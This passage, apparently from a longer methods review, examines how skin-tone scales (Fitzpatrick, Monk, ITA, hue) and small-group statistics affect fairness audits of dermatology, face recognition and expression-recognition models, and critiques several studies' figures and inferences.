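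*Envisage* (2026), which describes software that previews the results of facial surgery, splits 65 test cases by Monk skin tone. Five of the ten tones have no cases, one has a single case, and tones 5 and 6 together have 58. The average score for how well the preview preserves the person's identity is 0.87 for tone 5, 0.88 for tone 6 and 0.79 for tone 7. Only four people have tone 7, which is too few to support a claim, according to the paper.

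#### Dealing with small groups

Auditors usually drop small groups or merge them into an "other" category, according to *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024). Either way, the audit gives no separate result for these groups. The paper instead fits one regression to all the groups and reports reliable estimates even for those with fewer than 25 cases.

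A permutation test can show whether a gap is larger than chance would produce. The auditor shuffles the group labels among the people, leaving the model's results unchanged, and recomputes the largest gap. Repeating this thousands of times shows how often random groups of the same sizes produce a gap at least as large as the real one. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit procedure for medical risk models, uses 5,000 shuffles. It flags groups below a minimum size without testing them, and it cautions that having too little data to detect a disparity is not evidence that none exists.

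In the 600-image example, a 12-point gap on this test would be unremarkable with ten groups but would almost never occur by chance with two.

### Why summaries of disparity run high

The best-to-worst gap is one way to summarize differences between groups' results. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six, including the ratio of best to worst, the average distance from the mean and the variance between groups. All six overstate the true disparity on average.

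When all the groups have the same true accuracy, the true disparity is zero, but the measured accuracies scatter a little around the common value. A measure of disparity cannot go below zero, so the scatter can only push it up. When the groups do differ, the errors only partly cancel. For measures built on absolute distances, Lum and colleagues prove this with Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average size of a noisy difference is at least the size of the average difference.

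For the variance, they can say exactly how large the excess is. Let $\mu_k$ be the true accuracy of group $k$, $Y_k$ its measured accuracy, $\sigma_k$ the standard error of that measurement and $K$ the number of groups. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{variance of the } Y_k] = \text{variance of the } \mu_k + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \sigma_k^2$$

The last term is the average squared standard error, which an auditor can estimate from the data and subtract. Statisticians have used this correction since the 1950s. For the classifier with error rates of 5% and 20%, the true variance across the ten tones is 40 squared percentage points. With 60 people per tone, noise adds about 11.7, so the auditor would measure 51.7 on average, and the correction would bring that average back to 40.

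Lum and colleagues also simulated audits that divided 5,000 people evenly into five to 150 groups. All six measures overstated the disparity more as the number of groups increased. An auditor who measured disparities across 15 age groups and across 40 languages would tend to find larger ones across languages, even if the true disparities were the same size.

#### Correcting twice

An auditor will also want a margin of error, and often gets one with the bootstrap. A computer draws a new random sample from the test results, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the disparity. It does this many times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the disparities.

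The bootstrap adds noise of its own. The original test results already differ from the truth by chance, and each new sample differs from those results by chance again, so the squared error is nearly twice as large. Subtracting it once is no longer enough. For a group of $n_k$ people, the term $\sigma_k^2$ in the correction becomes

$$\left(2 - \frac{1}{n_k}\right)\sigma_k^2$$

Lum and colleagues call the result the double-corrected estimator. They tested it on simulated audits of 100 groups, running each set-up 1,000 times. When all the groups had the same true accuracy, the uncorrected and single-corrected 95% intervals never contained the true variance of zero, while the double-corrected intervals contained it in more than 99% of runs. When the groups' true accuracy differed, the uncorrected intervals contained the true variance in 10% to 15% of runs, the single-corrected ones in 60% to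 68%, and the double-corrected ones in 93% to 95%.

The correction can change an audit's conclusion. Lum and colleagues trained a model on 1994 US census records to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, and measured the share of high earners it correctly identified in each race and age group. The smallest age group held 0.1% of the test set, or about 15 people. The uncorrected intervals indicated clear disparities by both race and age, but the double-corrected intervals included zero.

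This method works well for deciding whether many groups differ at all. It is less useful for finding out how badly the worst-served group fares, because it corrects the variance but not the best-to-worst gap. A variance of 40 squared points could come from high error rates for two tones or from a steady rise across all ten. An interval that includes zero means only that the data cannot rule out equal performance.

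### Race categories in an emergency department

Noise could in principle explain much of the extra variation that appears when auditors use finer categories. *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance* (Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2023) tested for this in the medical records of about 418,000 visits to the emergency department of a Boston hospital. Patients could describe themselves with a broad category, such as "Asian", or a narrower one, such as "Asian – Chinese", which gave four coarse groups and 26 granular ones.

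The team evaluated models that predict three outcomes: whether a patient will need admission, will die or need intensive care, or will come back within 72 hours. They used four performance measures for each outcome, which made 12 comparisons. In each, they compared the standard deviation between the four coarse groups with the average standard deviation between the granular groups inside a coarse group. The variation inside the coarse groups was larger in nine of the 12, in some cases more than twice as large.

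Granular groups are smaller, so their results are noisier, and that noise alone could have produced the pattern. So Movva and colleagues randomly cut the coarse groups down to the same average size as the granular ones. The variation inside the coarse groups was still larger in the same nine comparisons. They also used the standard deviation rather than the best-to-worst gap, so having more groups did not by itself inflate the result.

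Merging groups can hide a gap, as it does for Brazilian patients. The hospital's coding counts them as White, and they are 820 of about 126,000 patients in that group, so they hardly affect its average. All three models did significantly worse for Brazilian patients than for White patients as a whole, on a measure that combines the share of true cases a model finds with the share of its flagged cases that are correct. The hospital admits Brazilian patients less often than other White patients, and the admission model underestimates their risk, so it misses more of those who need admission.

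Part of the variation arises because the measure used for that comparison tends to be higher in groups where more patients have the outcome, even if a model is no better at distinguishing them from patients who don't. But another measure, which does not depend on how common the outcome is, also varied significantly within some coarse groups. The finding comes from one hospital, and the groups that fare badly may well be different elsewhere.

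### Merging for the audit and merging for training

Some developers also use groups to train a separate model for each skin type, so the grouping changes the models as well as the audit. *The Impact of Skin Tone Label Granularity on the Performance and Fairness* (Shah, Sankhe and colleagues, 2025) examines this use, and people could easily mistake its result for one about audits.

They combined two collections of skin photographs and trained models to tell benign from malignant growths. Every model learned from 165 images, and the test set had 50 images each of Fitzpatrick types I–II, III–IV and V–VI. The team repeated everything 20 times and averaged the results. These are the balanced accuracies:

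| Training images | Types I–II | Types III–IV | Types V–VI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers from all three groups | 76% | 81% | 85% |
| Only the group being tested | 79% | 83% | 84% |
| Types I–IV merged | 75% | 79% | – |

Merging the two lighter groups for training lowered performance on each by about 4 points compared with training separate models. The team considers the loss statistically significant for types I–II but not for types III–IV.

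Shah and colleagues take this as evidence that coarse labels harm performance. But they kept the training set at 165 images, so the merged model was trained on only about half as many images of each group as the separate models were. A developer who merges two groups would normally pool their images and have a larger training set. The experiment doesn't show whether the extra images would make up for the coarser labels.

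The first row of the table describes one model with fixed predictions, so it can show how grouping alone changes the gap. With three groups, the gap is 9 points. If an auditor merges types I to IV, their balanced accuracy is the average of 76% and 81%, or 78.5%, and the gap to types V–VI falls to 6.5 points. The merger hides how poorly the model does on the lightest skin, its worst group.

With three groups of 50 and a true accuracy of 80% for everybody, a single run would show a gap of almost 10 points by chance. Averaging over 20 runs reduces this noise, but the runs cannot be independent, since the two collections had only 216 usable images of types V and VI. The 9-point gap and the significance tests are therefore less certain than 20 repetitions would suggest.

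### Fitting a curve instead of forming groups

If the auditor has a measured value for each person, such as L* or ITA, there is no need to form groups. A regression can estimate the error rate as a function of skin tone. Because each prediction is either right or wrong, the usual choice is logistic regression:

$$\log\frac{e(x)}{1-e(x)} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x$$

Here $x$ is the person's skin lightness and $e(x)$ is the error rate at that lightness. Errors become more common as skin gets lighter if $\beta_1$ is positive, and less common if it is negative.

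Treating skin tone as a continuous ITA value avoids a problem with grouping. People with ITA values of 27° and 29° look nearly the same but fall in different bands, while people at 11° and 27° share one. *Non-linear relationships in clinical research* (Chesnaye, van Diepen and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example. A patient can gain or lose a diagnosis of chronic kidney disease on a birthday, with no change in the kidneys, because the cut-off depends on age group.

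Fitting a curve also makes better use of the data than dividing it into groups. In the 600-image test of a model that is right 90% of the time for everybody, ten groups gave an average gap of 12 points by chance. The two ends of a straight line fitted to the same results differ by only about 3 points on average, because all 600 images help to determine the slope.

#### What the curve assumes about shape

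The gain in precision comes from assuming how the error rate changes with tone, and that assumption may be wrong. Suppose we fit a straight line to the classifier with error rates of 5% for tones 1 to 8 and 20% for tones 9 and 10. The line gives an error rate of 1.5% at tone 1, 11.6% at tone 8 and 14.5% at tone 10. It understates the error rate for tones 9 and 10 and more than doubles it for tone 8.

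A straight line can also miss a problem completely. In *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics* (2022), face recognition software more often mistook two people for the same person when the skin in both photographs was very dark or very bright than when it was in between. If error rates rise equally at both ends of the scale, a straight line fitted to them is flat. Comparing two groups can hide the same pattern. If the error rate is 10% for tones 1, 2, 9 and 10 and 4% for the rest, and each tone is equally common, the lighter and darker halves both have an error rate of 6.4%, so the gap is zero.

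So using groups also means assuming a shape, in which the error rate is constant inside each group and jumps at the boundary. *State of the art in selection of variables and functional forms* notes that some analysts wrongly think of categories as "model-free".

More flexible curves can follow a U-shaped pattern or a sudden rise. A spline joins several short curves end to end at points called knots, and a generalised additive model automatically sets how much the curve bends by penalising wiggles. As Chesnaye and colleagues explain, a curve that is free to bend will also follow noise. Dividing the data into ten groups has a similar problem.

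Splines behave erratically near the ends of the data, so analysts commonly force them to be straight there. Many skin-tone collections have the fewest people at the dark end, which is often the part the auditor cares about most. Estimates for that end then depend largely on the straight-line assumption, when they should depend on data.

Paxton and colleagues used logistic curves to estimate how accuracy varied within skin type 1, which covers ITA values above 55° and had an unremarkable average accuracy. That average hid a drop in estimated accuracy between 60° and 120°, of about 20% for ResNet and 10% to 12% for the other two networks. But an ITA above 90° requires a negative b*, meaning bluish pixels, so the part of these curves above 90° probably reflects lighting and image processing more than very pale skin.

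#### What the curve assumes about sampling

Measuring skin tone on a continuous scale does not make up for people missing from the test set. In *Exploring the Impact of Skin Color on Skin Lesion Segmentation*, Paxton, Kapo and colleagues (2026) studied software that draws an outline around a mole or tumour. They treated skin tone as continuous and found that it was only weakly related to the quality of the outline, with correlations mostly below 0.2. The contrast between the lesion and the surrounding skin mattered more, which makes sense because a faint edge is harder to trace. But nearly all their pictures showed light skin, and they caution that the data have little power to reveal a difference on dark skin. Skin tone could still matter there, for instance by lowering the contrast.

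The people in the test set also have to resemble those the system will meet. Suppose a clinic photographs light-skinned patients at every stage of a disease but sees dark-skinned patients only once it is advanced and easy to recognise. Accuracy will then seem to improve as skin gets darker, whether the auditor uses two groups or a spline. Something like this could even explain why the balanced model of Shah and colleagues did best on the darkest skin. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) argues that when selection into a data set is biased, group comparisons can be invalid, and so can some of the statistical tests proposed as alternatives. The auditor has to state how people were selected, and the test results alone cannot confirm that account.

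Fitting a curve doesn't fully remove the choice of boundaries either, because an auditor who reports a single gap still has to pick two skin tones to compare. On the straight line fitted above, the gap is 13.1 points between tones 1 and 10 but 10.2 points between tones 2 and 9. Readers can at least see which tones the auditor picked, and they can pick their own if the auditor plots the whole curve with its margin of error.

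## One model audited with two scales

A researcher can see how much the choice of scale matters by sorting the same model outputs twice, once with each scale. Any change in the gap then comes from the sorting. Two studies from 2025 did this, one with a melanoma classifier and the other with software that reads facial expressions. A third tested a single skin-tone classifier on both the Fitzpatrick and Monk scales. All three favour the newer method, but their results support it less well than their abstracts suggest.

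### Four instruments on 64 patients

The most thorough comparison, *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling* (Weir, Li and colleagues, 2025), comes from a cancer centre in New York. It covered 64 patients, with 10 to 12 of each Fitzpatrick type, and 1,329 areas of skin. These included up to 13 moles or other lesions per patient and 11 standard places such as the forehead, the forearm and the sole of the foot.

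A dermatologist assigned each patient a Fitzpatrick type, based on how the patient expected to burn and tan after an hour outdoors without sunscreen. That type applied to every spot on the patient's body. For the Monk scale and the 138-swatch Pantone guide, two raters looked at each spot separately. The team also took three readings with a Delfin colour meter at each standard place on 47 of the patients.

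The raters agreed well on Monk tones, with a weighted kappa of 0.75, but much less on Pantone swatches (0.45 for darkness and 0.37 for undertone). Repeated meter readings agreed almost perfectly. Agreement on Monk tones was higher than Cu and colleagues found with cropped photographs, perhaps because these raters saw the patients in person.

One rater later repeated the Monk ratings on whole-body photographs. Under white light, the rater chose tones 0.7 of a step lighter on average than in person. Under cross-polarised light, which removes glare from the skin, the ratings were 0.15 of a step darker. So changing only the lighting would move some patients into a different group.

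### How tightly the categories cluster

If a scale records colour, spots with the same label should have similar meter readings. Weir and colleagues tested this on 501 spots, using only lightness (L*) and yellowness (b*). They calculated the Davies–Bouldin index, which compares the spread within categories with the distance between them:

$$DB = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\max_{j \neq i}\frac{s_i + s_j}{d_{ij}}$$

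Here $K$ is the number of categories, $s_i$ is the typical distance of a spot in category $i$ from that category's centre, and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between two centres. For each category, the formula uses the other category that overlaps with it most. Lower values are better. If skin colours were spread evenly along a line and divided without error into equal bands, the index would be about 0.6 for any number of bands.

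Monk scored 2.70, Pantone 7.59 and Fitzpatrick 10.59. These differences look larger than they are, because the index rises sharply when two categories have nearly the same centre. If two categories each have a spread of 8 units, moving their centres from 2 units apart to 1 doubles the ratio of combined spread to distance from 8 to 16, even though the categories already overlapped almost completely.

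A second measure, the silhouette index, compares a spot's distance from its own category with its distance from the nearest other one, and runs from −1 to 1. It was close to 0 for all three scales, so a typical spot was about as close to another category as to its own, even on the Monk scale.

The design also put Fitzpatrick at a disadvantage. A patient's forehead and sole share one Fitzpatrick type even if their colours differ greatly, while the Monk raters could give them different tones. Weir and colleagues also analysed each body site separately, which removes most of this disadvantage. Fitzpatrick still had the worst Davies–Bouldin index at most sites, although Pantone had the worst silhouette index at all of them. The finding that Fitzpatrick types record colour poorly therefore holds and agrees with the meter readings that Cook and colleagues collected, but Monk's advantage is modest.

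### Images against the meter

Weir and colleagues used the same patients to directly test ITA calculated from dermoscopic images, the method Kalb and colleagues used in their three conflicting audits of one classifier. They photographed each spot in four ways, with and without polarised light and with the lens touching the skin or held away from it. They then compared the median ITA in each image with the meter's value at 474 spots. The intraclass correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement, was between 0.00 and 0.19.

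Agreement this poor means such image values cannot replace a meter reading. They might still put patients in roughly the right order, as the two mismatched colour meters did. The lighting mode also shifted both lightness and yellowness. *Colorimeter-Supervised Skin Tone Estimation from Dermatoscopic Images for Fairness Auditing* (2026) uses these patients to train a neural network that estimates ITA and Fitzpatrick type from the image, so that the network can learn to correct for such shifts.

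People did better than the pixel formula, though on a different task. Weir and colleagues had 1,327 users of a labelling app, many of them students, practise with feedback and then guess Fitzpatrick types from close-ups of lesions. The majority label matched the dermatologist's type 55.8% of the time overall, 79.6% for type VI and 36.1% for type IV.

### A melanoma classifier sorted twice

Weir and colleagues then ran ADAE, an open-source classifier that won a 2020 melanoma competition, on images of 587 benign lesions. ADAE gives each image a score from 0% to 100%, where higher means more likely to be melanoma. They sorted the scores by Fitzpatrick type and again by Monk tone, and compared groups in pairs using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

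$$D = \max_x \left| F_1(x) - F_2(x) \right|$$

$F_1(x)$ and $F_2(x)$ are the shares of each group's lesions that score $x$ or less. If 80% of one group's lesions score 2% or less and 60% of the other's do, $D$ is at least 0.20.

$D$ rose slightly as Fitzpatrick types got further apart, and much more as Monk tones did. Weir and colleagues suggest that the Monk scale may therefore better capture differences in the classifier's behavior, and they propose it as a more sensitive tool for fairness tests.

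#### What chance would produce

Like other measures of disparity, $D$ runs high by chance, especially in small groups. For two groups of $n$ and $m$ independent lesions with no true difference, its average value is roughly

$$0.87\sqrt{\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{m}}$$

The Fitzpatrick groups are nearly equal in size, with 91 to 110 lesions each. The Monk groups range from 131 lesions for tone 3 to 27 for tone 8, 11 for tone 9 and none for tone 10. Chance alone gives a $D$ of about 0.13 between Fitzpatrick types I and VI, which have 92 and 99 lesions, and about 0.29 between Monk tones 1 and 9, which have 53 and 11.

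The formula also gives the average for all pairs of groups that are a given number of steps apart:

| Steps apart | Expected $D$ by chance, Fitzpatrick | Expected $D$ by chance, Monk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 7 | – | 0.24 |
| 8 | – | 0.29 |

So even if ADAE treated all skin alike, $D$ would stay nearly flat across Fitzpatrick types and rise across Monk tones, because the smallest Monk groups are at the dark end of the scale and the widest comparisons have to include them. Weir and colleagues describe the same pattern and take it as a sign that the Monk scale is more sensitive.

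The lesions are not independent either. Each patient contributed an average of about nine lesions, and lesions from the same person, photographed with the same camera, probably get similar scores. This makes the chance values too low for both scales. The 11 lesions at tone 9 could have come from very few people.

#### What might be real

The classifier may still treat very dark skin differently. Its scores were similar across Fitzpatrick types except for type VI, and across Monk tones except for 8 and 9, where the average score was higher. Both exceptions are at the dark end of the range. Tones 8 and 9 have 38 lesions in total and type VI has 99, so type VI must include many lesions on lighter skin. If only the darkest skin raises the score, grouping it with lighter skin in type VI dilutes the effect.

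The Monk labels also have the advantage of describing the skin around the lesion, which is what ADAE receives. That advantage comes from labelling each lesion, not from the scale itself, so a fair comparison would label either every lesion or every patient on both scales. The app users assigned their Fitzpatrick labels lesion by lesion, so those labels would allow a rough version of this comparison.

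Shuffling the labels would show how much of the steeper rise on the Monk scale is due to chance. The shuffle would have to account for groups of lesions coming from the same patient. Anyone can try this, because ADAE and Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center's *MSKCC Skin Tone Labeling Dataset* are both public.

If the difference in scores is real, the group whose benign lesions score higher would have more false alarms at any fixed cut-off. But the test included no melanomas, so it cannot show whether ADAE misses more cancers on dark skin.

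### Facial expressions under two colour measures

Cabanas and colleagues compared two ways of sorting faces by pixel colour. They trained a small neural network to recognise eight expressions in AffectNet, a large collection of faces from the web, and tested it on 2,864 images, of which it classified about 40% correctly. They sorted the test faces into light, medium and dark groups twice, once by ITA and once by a method based on lightness and hue.

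Their main measure was the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's "angry" labels that are correct) with recall (the share of angry faces that it finds). They report a gap of 0.050 between the best-served and worst-served groups under ITA and 0.080 under lightness and hue. For recall alone, the gaps are 0.091 and 0.106. These figures are the basis for their warning that ITA may hide disparities affecting darker-skinned people.

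The paper also gives the scores for each expression. Averaging them over the eight expressions, which is how the paper defines its F1 gap, gives the following:

| Score and sorting method | Light | Medium | Dark | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, ITA | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Recall, lightness and hue | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| F1, ITA | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| F1, lightness and hue | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.03 |

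The recall gaps closely match the published ones, but the F1 gaps do not, and ITA now has the larger F1 gap. Either the paper's figures contain a mistake or its F1 gap was calculated differently from the definition it gives.

A bigger problem is that the dark group has the highest score in three of the four rows. The recall gap is larger under lightness and hue because the model appears to do best on dark-skinned people, so the larger gap is not evidence of a hidden disadvantage for them.

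It would be just as unwise to conclude that the model favours dark skin, because the dark group has only 52 images, or between six and seven per expression on average. Under lightness and hue, the model's recall for this group is 1.00 for neutral faces and 0.20 for disgust. If the group had only two neutral faces and the model had misread one, the group's average recall would fall from 0.50 to 0.44 and the gap from 0.106 to 0.044.

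#### Different boundaries as well as different measures

The two methods also use different cutoffs for dark skin. Under ITA, a face is dark below 30°, which means a lightness below about 59 for a face with b* = 15. Under the lightness and hue method, a face is dark at a lightness of 37 or below, so a face with a lightness of 50 would normally be dark under ITA and medium under the other method.

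Hue plays only a small part. A special rule uses it to move certain brown colours into the dark group, and the paper mentions two borderline faces that this rule reclassified. The comparison therefore cannot show how much of the change in the gap comes from adding hue and how much from moving the boundary.

### A tone classifier with two very different scores

In *Beyond Fitzpatrick*, Ulrich, Zink and colleagues (2025) studied only the labelling step and did not measure a fairness gap. Their software finds the forearms or the bridge of the nose in a picture, calculates the ITA of those pixels and converts it to a Fitzpatrick type and a Monk tone. On photographs of patients in Munich, its labels matched those of trained researchers 89% to 92% of the time on the Monk scale, but only 0% to 20% on the Fitzpatrick scale. They conclude that the Monk scale suits this task better.

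Their definition of accuracy allows a deviation of 10%. On a ten-point scale that is one whole step, so a Monk tone of 5 counts as correct if the researchers chose 4, 5 or 6. On a six-point scale it is 0.6 of a step, so a Fitzpatrick type has to match exactly. They also report what they call sufficient accuracy, with a margin of 20%, which allows Fitzpatrick labels to be one type off. This gives a closer comparison:

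| Images | Monk, within one tone | Fitzpatrick, exact | Fitzpatrick, within one type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients, face | 89.0% | 20.2% | 42.2% |
| Patients, arm | 91.6% | 0.5% | 6.1% |
| AI-generated, face | 84.2% | 10.3% | 58.3% |
| AI-generated, arm | 89.0% | 66.7% | 91.6% |

When labels one step off count as correct on both scales, Monk is still far ahead on the patients, but Fitzpatrick is slightly ahead on the AI-generated arms. One step is a larger share of the six-type Fitzpatrick scale than of the ten-tone Monk scale, so this comparison somewhat favors Fitzpatrick. Random guessing would land within one step 44% of the time on Fitzpatrick and 28% of the time on Monk. *Detecting Melanoma Fairly* (2022) also counts labels one type off as correct, so the 60.6% accuracy it reports for a Fitzpatrick labelling method calls for the same caution.

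Ulrich and colleagues justify the tolerance by saying that each Monk tone covers a narrow range of ITA, but in their own conversion table the middle tones cover wide ranges. They calculated the ITA of each Monk swatch and put the boundaries halfway between neighbouring values. Because the fifth and sixth swatches are far apart, tone 5 covers 27 degrees and tone 6 covers 35, compared with 14 and 13 for the standard "light" and "intermediate" bands.

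With the tolerance added, if the researchers label a patient as tone 5, any ITA from −4.6° to 68.2° counts as correct, a range that runs from "brown" to "very light". For the face whose ITA went from 33.7° to 7.6° in dim light, both values would count as correct. On the Fitzpatrick scale, the same error would usually count as a failure.

This may explain why the table shows the software getting the Fitzpatrick type right for the arms of only one patient out of 214. Random guessing among the six types would have been right for about 36. A score so far below chance suggests a consistent error in the measured colour or its conversion. Most of an error like that could have gone undetected in the Monk score.

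### Does a larger gap mean a better scale?

Weir and colleagues say that a labelling method needs construct validity, generalisability and the capacity to detect unequal performance by AI. The last is hard to judge from an audit alone. A larger difference under Monk than under Fitzpatrick shows that Monk is the more sensitive scale only if the difference is real. The usual evidence that it is real is the audit itself, so the argument is circular.

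Cabanas and colleagues defend the inference. Better grouping, they write, can reveal biases that a noisier measure masks, so a higher disparity "may reflect more accurate measurement rather than worsened fairness". They are right that the model has not become less fair, since its predictions are the same under both methods. (Elsewhere the paper says that ITA "may offer marginally improved fairness", which confuses the instrument with the model.)

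The rest of their defence depends on the kind of labelling error. When labelling errors are unrelated to the model's mistakes, they shrink the gap. In that case, the scale with the larger gap does have the better labels, provided both scales define the groups the same way and the samples are large.

When labeling errors are related to the model's mistakes, someone who prefers the scale with the larger gap can choose the worse scale. In the earlier example of badly lit photographs, labels taken from the pixels produced a gap of 13.8 points for a model with no actual gap, so this rule would lead them to choose those labels over perfect ones.

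Scales also differ in whom they count as dark. *Comparison of methods for characterizing skin pigment diversity* reports that, of 789 people, 26% counted as dark when others judged their Fitzpatrick type, 16% on the Monk scale, and 14% by an ITA below −30°, with only 7% below −50°. Two audits of the same model could report different gaps simply because one had almost twice as many people in its dark group.

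The rule does not always favour the same scale. *Investigating the accuracy of blood oxygen saturation measurements in common consumer smartwatches* tested several measures of error against skin tone. One was significantly related to Fitzpatrick type (p = 0.04), and none to ITA. The reasoning that favours Monk over Fitzpatrick would therefore favour Fitzpatrick over ITA, which is measured with a colour meter. More likely, the results differed because 11 of the 49 participants had no ITA value, or because one of several tests came out below 0.05 by chance.

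#### Choosing groups to make the gap large

Shilova, Malherbe and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables*, make the search for a large gap explicit. Their method looks for the boundaries in colour space that best separate people whom a model treats differently. With two groups, it maximises

$$\pi(1-\pi) \times \text{gap}^2$$

where $\pi$ is the share of people in one of the groups and the gap is the difference in how often the model gives a positive answer. The first part of the formula stops the method from picking out a tiny group with an extreme result. A 15-point gap for 2% of people scores 4.4, while an 8-point gap for 30% scores 13.4.

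A search like this will find some gap even in noise, so the result needs testing on people whose photographs were not used to choose the boundaries. Shilova and colleagues report that, for a given model, the patterns were stable across two collections of face photographs. This guards well against chance findings but less well against the effects of lighting. If people look darker in dim photographs and the model makes more errors on those photographs in one collection, the same will probably happen in the other.

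### Evidence from outside the audit

To avoid circular reasoning, a researcher needs information about the skin or the gap that does not come from the scales being tested.

Meter readings are one such source. The clustering test of Weir and colleagues is better evidence for Monk than their classifier test, because it measures whether the labels follow measured colour and does not depend on the size of any gap. But it relies on one make of meter. Sooriyaarachchi and colleagues found that a Delfin and a Nix differed by 14.9 colour units on average on the same foreheads, so the clustering would be worth repeating with another device.

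An independent check on the model's errors also helps. *The performance of 11 fingertip pulse oximeters during hypoxemia* compared the devices' readings with oxygen levels in arterial blood, and nine of the 11 did worse in the group with the darkest skin than in the group with the lightest. The blood test shows that the errors are real, even if the skin measure is disputed. In AffectNet, by contrast, the correct answers are annotators' opinions about what a face expresses.

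The most direct test would be to create a gap of known size and see which scale recovers it. *S-SYNTH* (Kim, Saharkhiz and colleagues, 2024) describes software that could do this, a skin simulator from the US Food and Drug Administration that lets a researcher set skin colour, hair, lesion shape and blood content separately. Benčević and colleagues used its images to rank ways of calculating ITA by how well they tracked the known melanin content, but did not consider fairness gaps.

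A researcher could take such images, have people label them with Monk tones and colour-based Fitzpatrick types, and simulate a classifier whose error rate depends on melanin in a known way. The better scale would be the one whose reported gap is closest to the gap built into the classifier, whether that is 10 points or zero. The researcher should also run a version in which bad lighting causes some of the errors, because a large gap is most misleading in that case. The experiment would test only Fitzpatrick types judged by eye, because simulated patients cannot report how they burn in the sun.

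The New York collection has images of the same spots on real patients under different lighting, so a researcher can change the lighting alone. If the gap then changes, part of it comes from something other than the patients' pigmentation.

Paxton and colleagues found that the contrast between a lesion and the skin around it correlated with the share of correctly labelled pixels at 0.64 or 0.65 in all three of their networks, far more strongly than skin tone did. Contrast's correlation with how well the drawn outline overlapped the true one was only 0.24 to 0.30. Preferring contrast to skin tone just because its correlation is larger would repeat the circular argument, but a researcher can test directly whether faint edges cause the errors by fading the edge of a lesion and leaving the rest of the picture alone.

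## What a light-to-dark scale leaves out

The Fitzpatrick and Monk scales, ITA and plain lightness all place people on a single line from light to dark. They don't record many other things, such as contrast with the surrounding skin, so an audit that uses only this line can miss a gap or attribute it to the wrong cause.

Suppose a face classifier errs on 15% of people with yellowish skin and 5% of people with reddish skin, however light or dark their skin is. An audit compares error rates for a lighter and a darker group. If half of each group has yellowish skin, both groups have an error rate of 10% and the audit finds no gap. If 70% of the darker group and 30% of the lighter group have yellowish skin, the error rates are 12% and 8%. The audit then reports a 4-point gap between the groups, although lightness has no effect on the errors.

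### Adding hue to lightness

Thong and colleagues sort faces into four groups by combining their split between red and yellow skin with a split by lightness, counting skin as light if L* is above 60. In FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 face photographs from the web, 34% of the faces are dark by this rule. Only 4.7% are both dark and yellow, which an audit of lightness alone would not show.

Hue also distinguishes some people whose skin is similar in lightness. In a set of studio portraits, lightness alone distinguished most White faces from Black ones. Asian, Latino and White faces had similar lightness, but the Asian faces were mostly on the yellow side of the hue scale. A developer who checked only lightness could cover the whole range with only White and Black people.

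#### Which face the cropping software kept

Twitter had software that cropped large pictures to a thumbnail by predicting which part would draw the eye. Thong and colleagues gave it pictures made of two portraits, one above the other, and recorded which face it kept. They used 739 portraits and 22,500 pairs, and rated each face with the Elo system from chess. Under this system, the probability that face $i$ beats face $j$ is

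$$p_i = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400}}$$

where $R_i$ and $R_j$ are the two ratings. The average ratings implied a 60.7% preference for light skin over dark and a 58.3% preference for red over yellow, or rating differences of about 76 and 58 points. Light-red faces did best and dark-yellow faces did worst. The software showed no significant preference between light-yellow and dark-red faces.

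The preference by hue was almost as strong as the one by lightness, but it may not be a preference for hue. The portraits came from ten groups, defined by gender and five ethnic labels. The comparisons covered all 45 pairings of different groups, and none were between faces from the same group. If the software disfavoured Asian faces because of their hair or the shape of their eyes, faces with yellow-hued skin would lose more often too. Pairing people of the same gender and ethnicity but different skin hue would help to separate these explanations.

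#### Matching two photographs of one person

Thong and colleagues also tested three open face recognition systems on 1,000 pairs of photographs, half of them showing the same person twice. The published accuracies imply the group sizes in this table:

| Group | Pairs | ArcFace | FaceNet | Dlib |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light, red | 387 | 96.1% | 95.6% | 94.8% |
| Light, yellow | 328 | 94.8% | 93.3% | 93.9% |
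| Dark, red | 161 | 92.6% | 93.2% | 94.4% |
| Dark, yellow | 124 | 96.8% | 95.2% | 92.7% |

For ArcFace, the gap between the best and worst of these groups is 4.2 points, compared with 1.1 points when faces are sorted by lightness alone and 0.3 when they are sorted by hue alone. ArcFace does worse on yellow skin among light faces but better on yellow skin among dark faces, so the two differences nearly cancel when an auditor sorts only by hue.

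The evidence for this pattern is weak, however. ArcFace made 12 errors on the dark-red pairs and 4 on the dark-yellow ones, and chance would produce a difference at least that large about one time in eight. Dlib made 9 errors in each of these groups. The paper also says that all three systems do better on red skin than on yellow, but in the table ArcFace was right on 95.1% of red pairs and 95.4% of yellow ones, so the paper seems to have swapped these two numbers.

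#### Making faces redder

The strongest evidence that hue matters comes from an experiment in which Thong and colleagues changed it. They used an image generator to rebuild 30,000 celebrity portraits, then made four edited versions of each: one with lighter skin, one darker, one redder and one yellower. They ran smile detectors from Microsoft and Amazon on every version and compared the results with those for the unedited rebuilds.

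| Skin edit | Microsoft, smiling | Microsoft, not smiling | Amazon, smiling | Amazon, not smiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3% | 80.8% | 92.8% | 93.7% |
| Lighter | 98.1% | 76.4% | 94.2% | 91.6% |
| Darker | 95.6% | 86.1% | 88.8% | 96.0% |
| Redder | 99.0% | 69.8% | 96.9% | 86.4% |
| Yellower | 95.2% | 87.2% | 88.0% | 96.7% |

Redder skin made both systems more likely to report a smile. Microsoft's accuracy on faces that weren't smiling fell by 11 points with redder skin, compared with 4 points with lighter skin. These drops are not strictly comparable, because the two edits may not have changed skin color by the same amount. But an audit limited to lightness would have missed the effect of redness in both systems.

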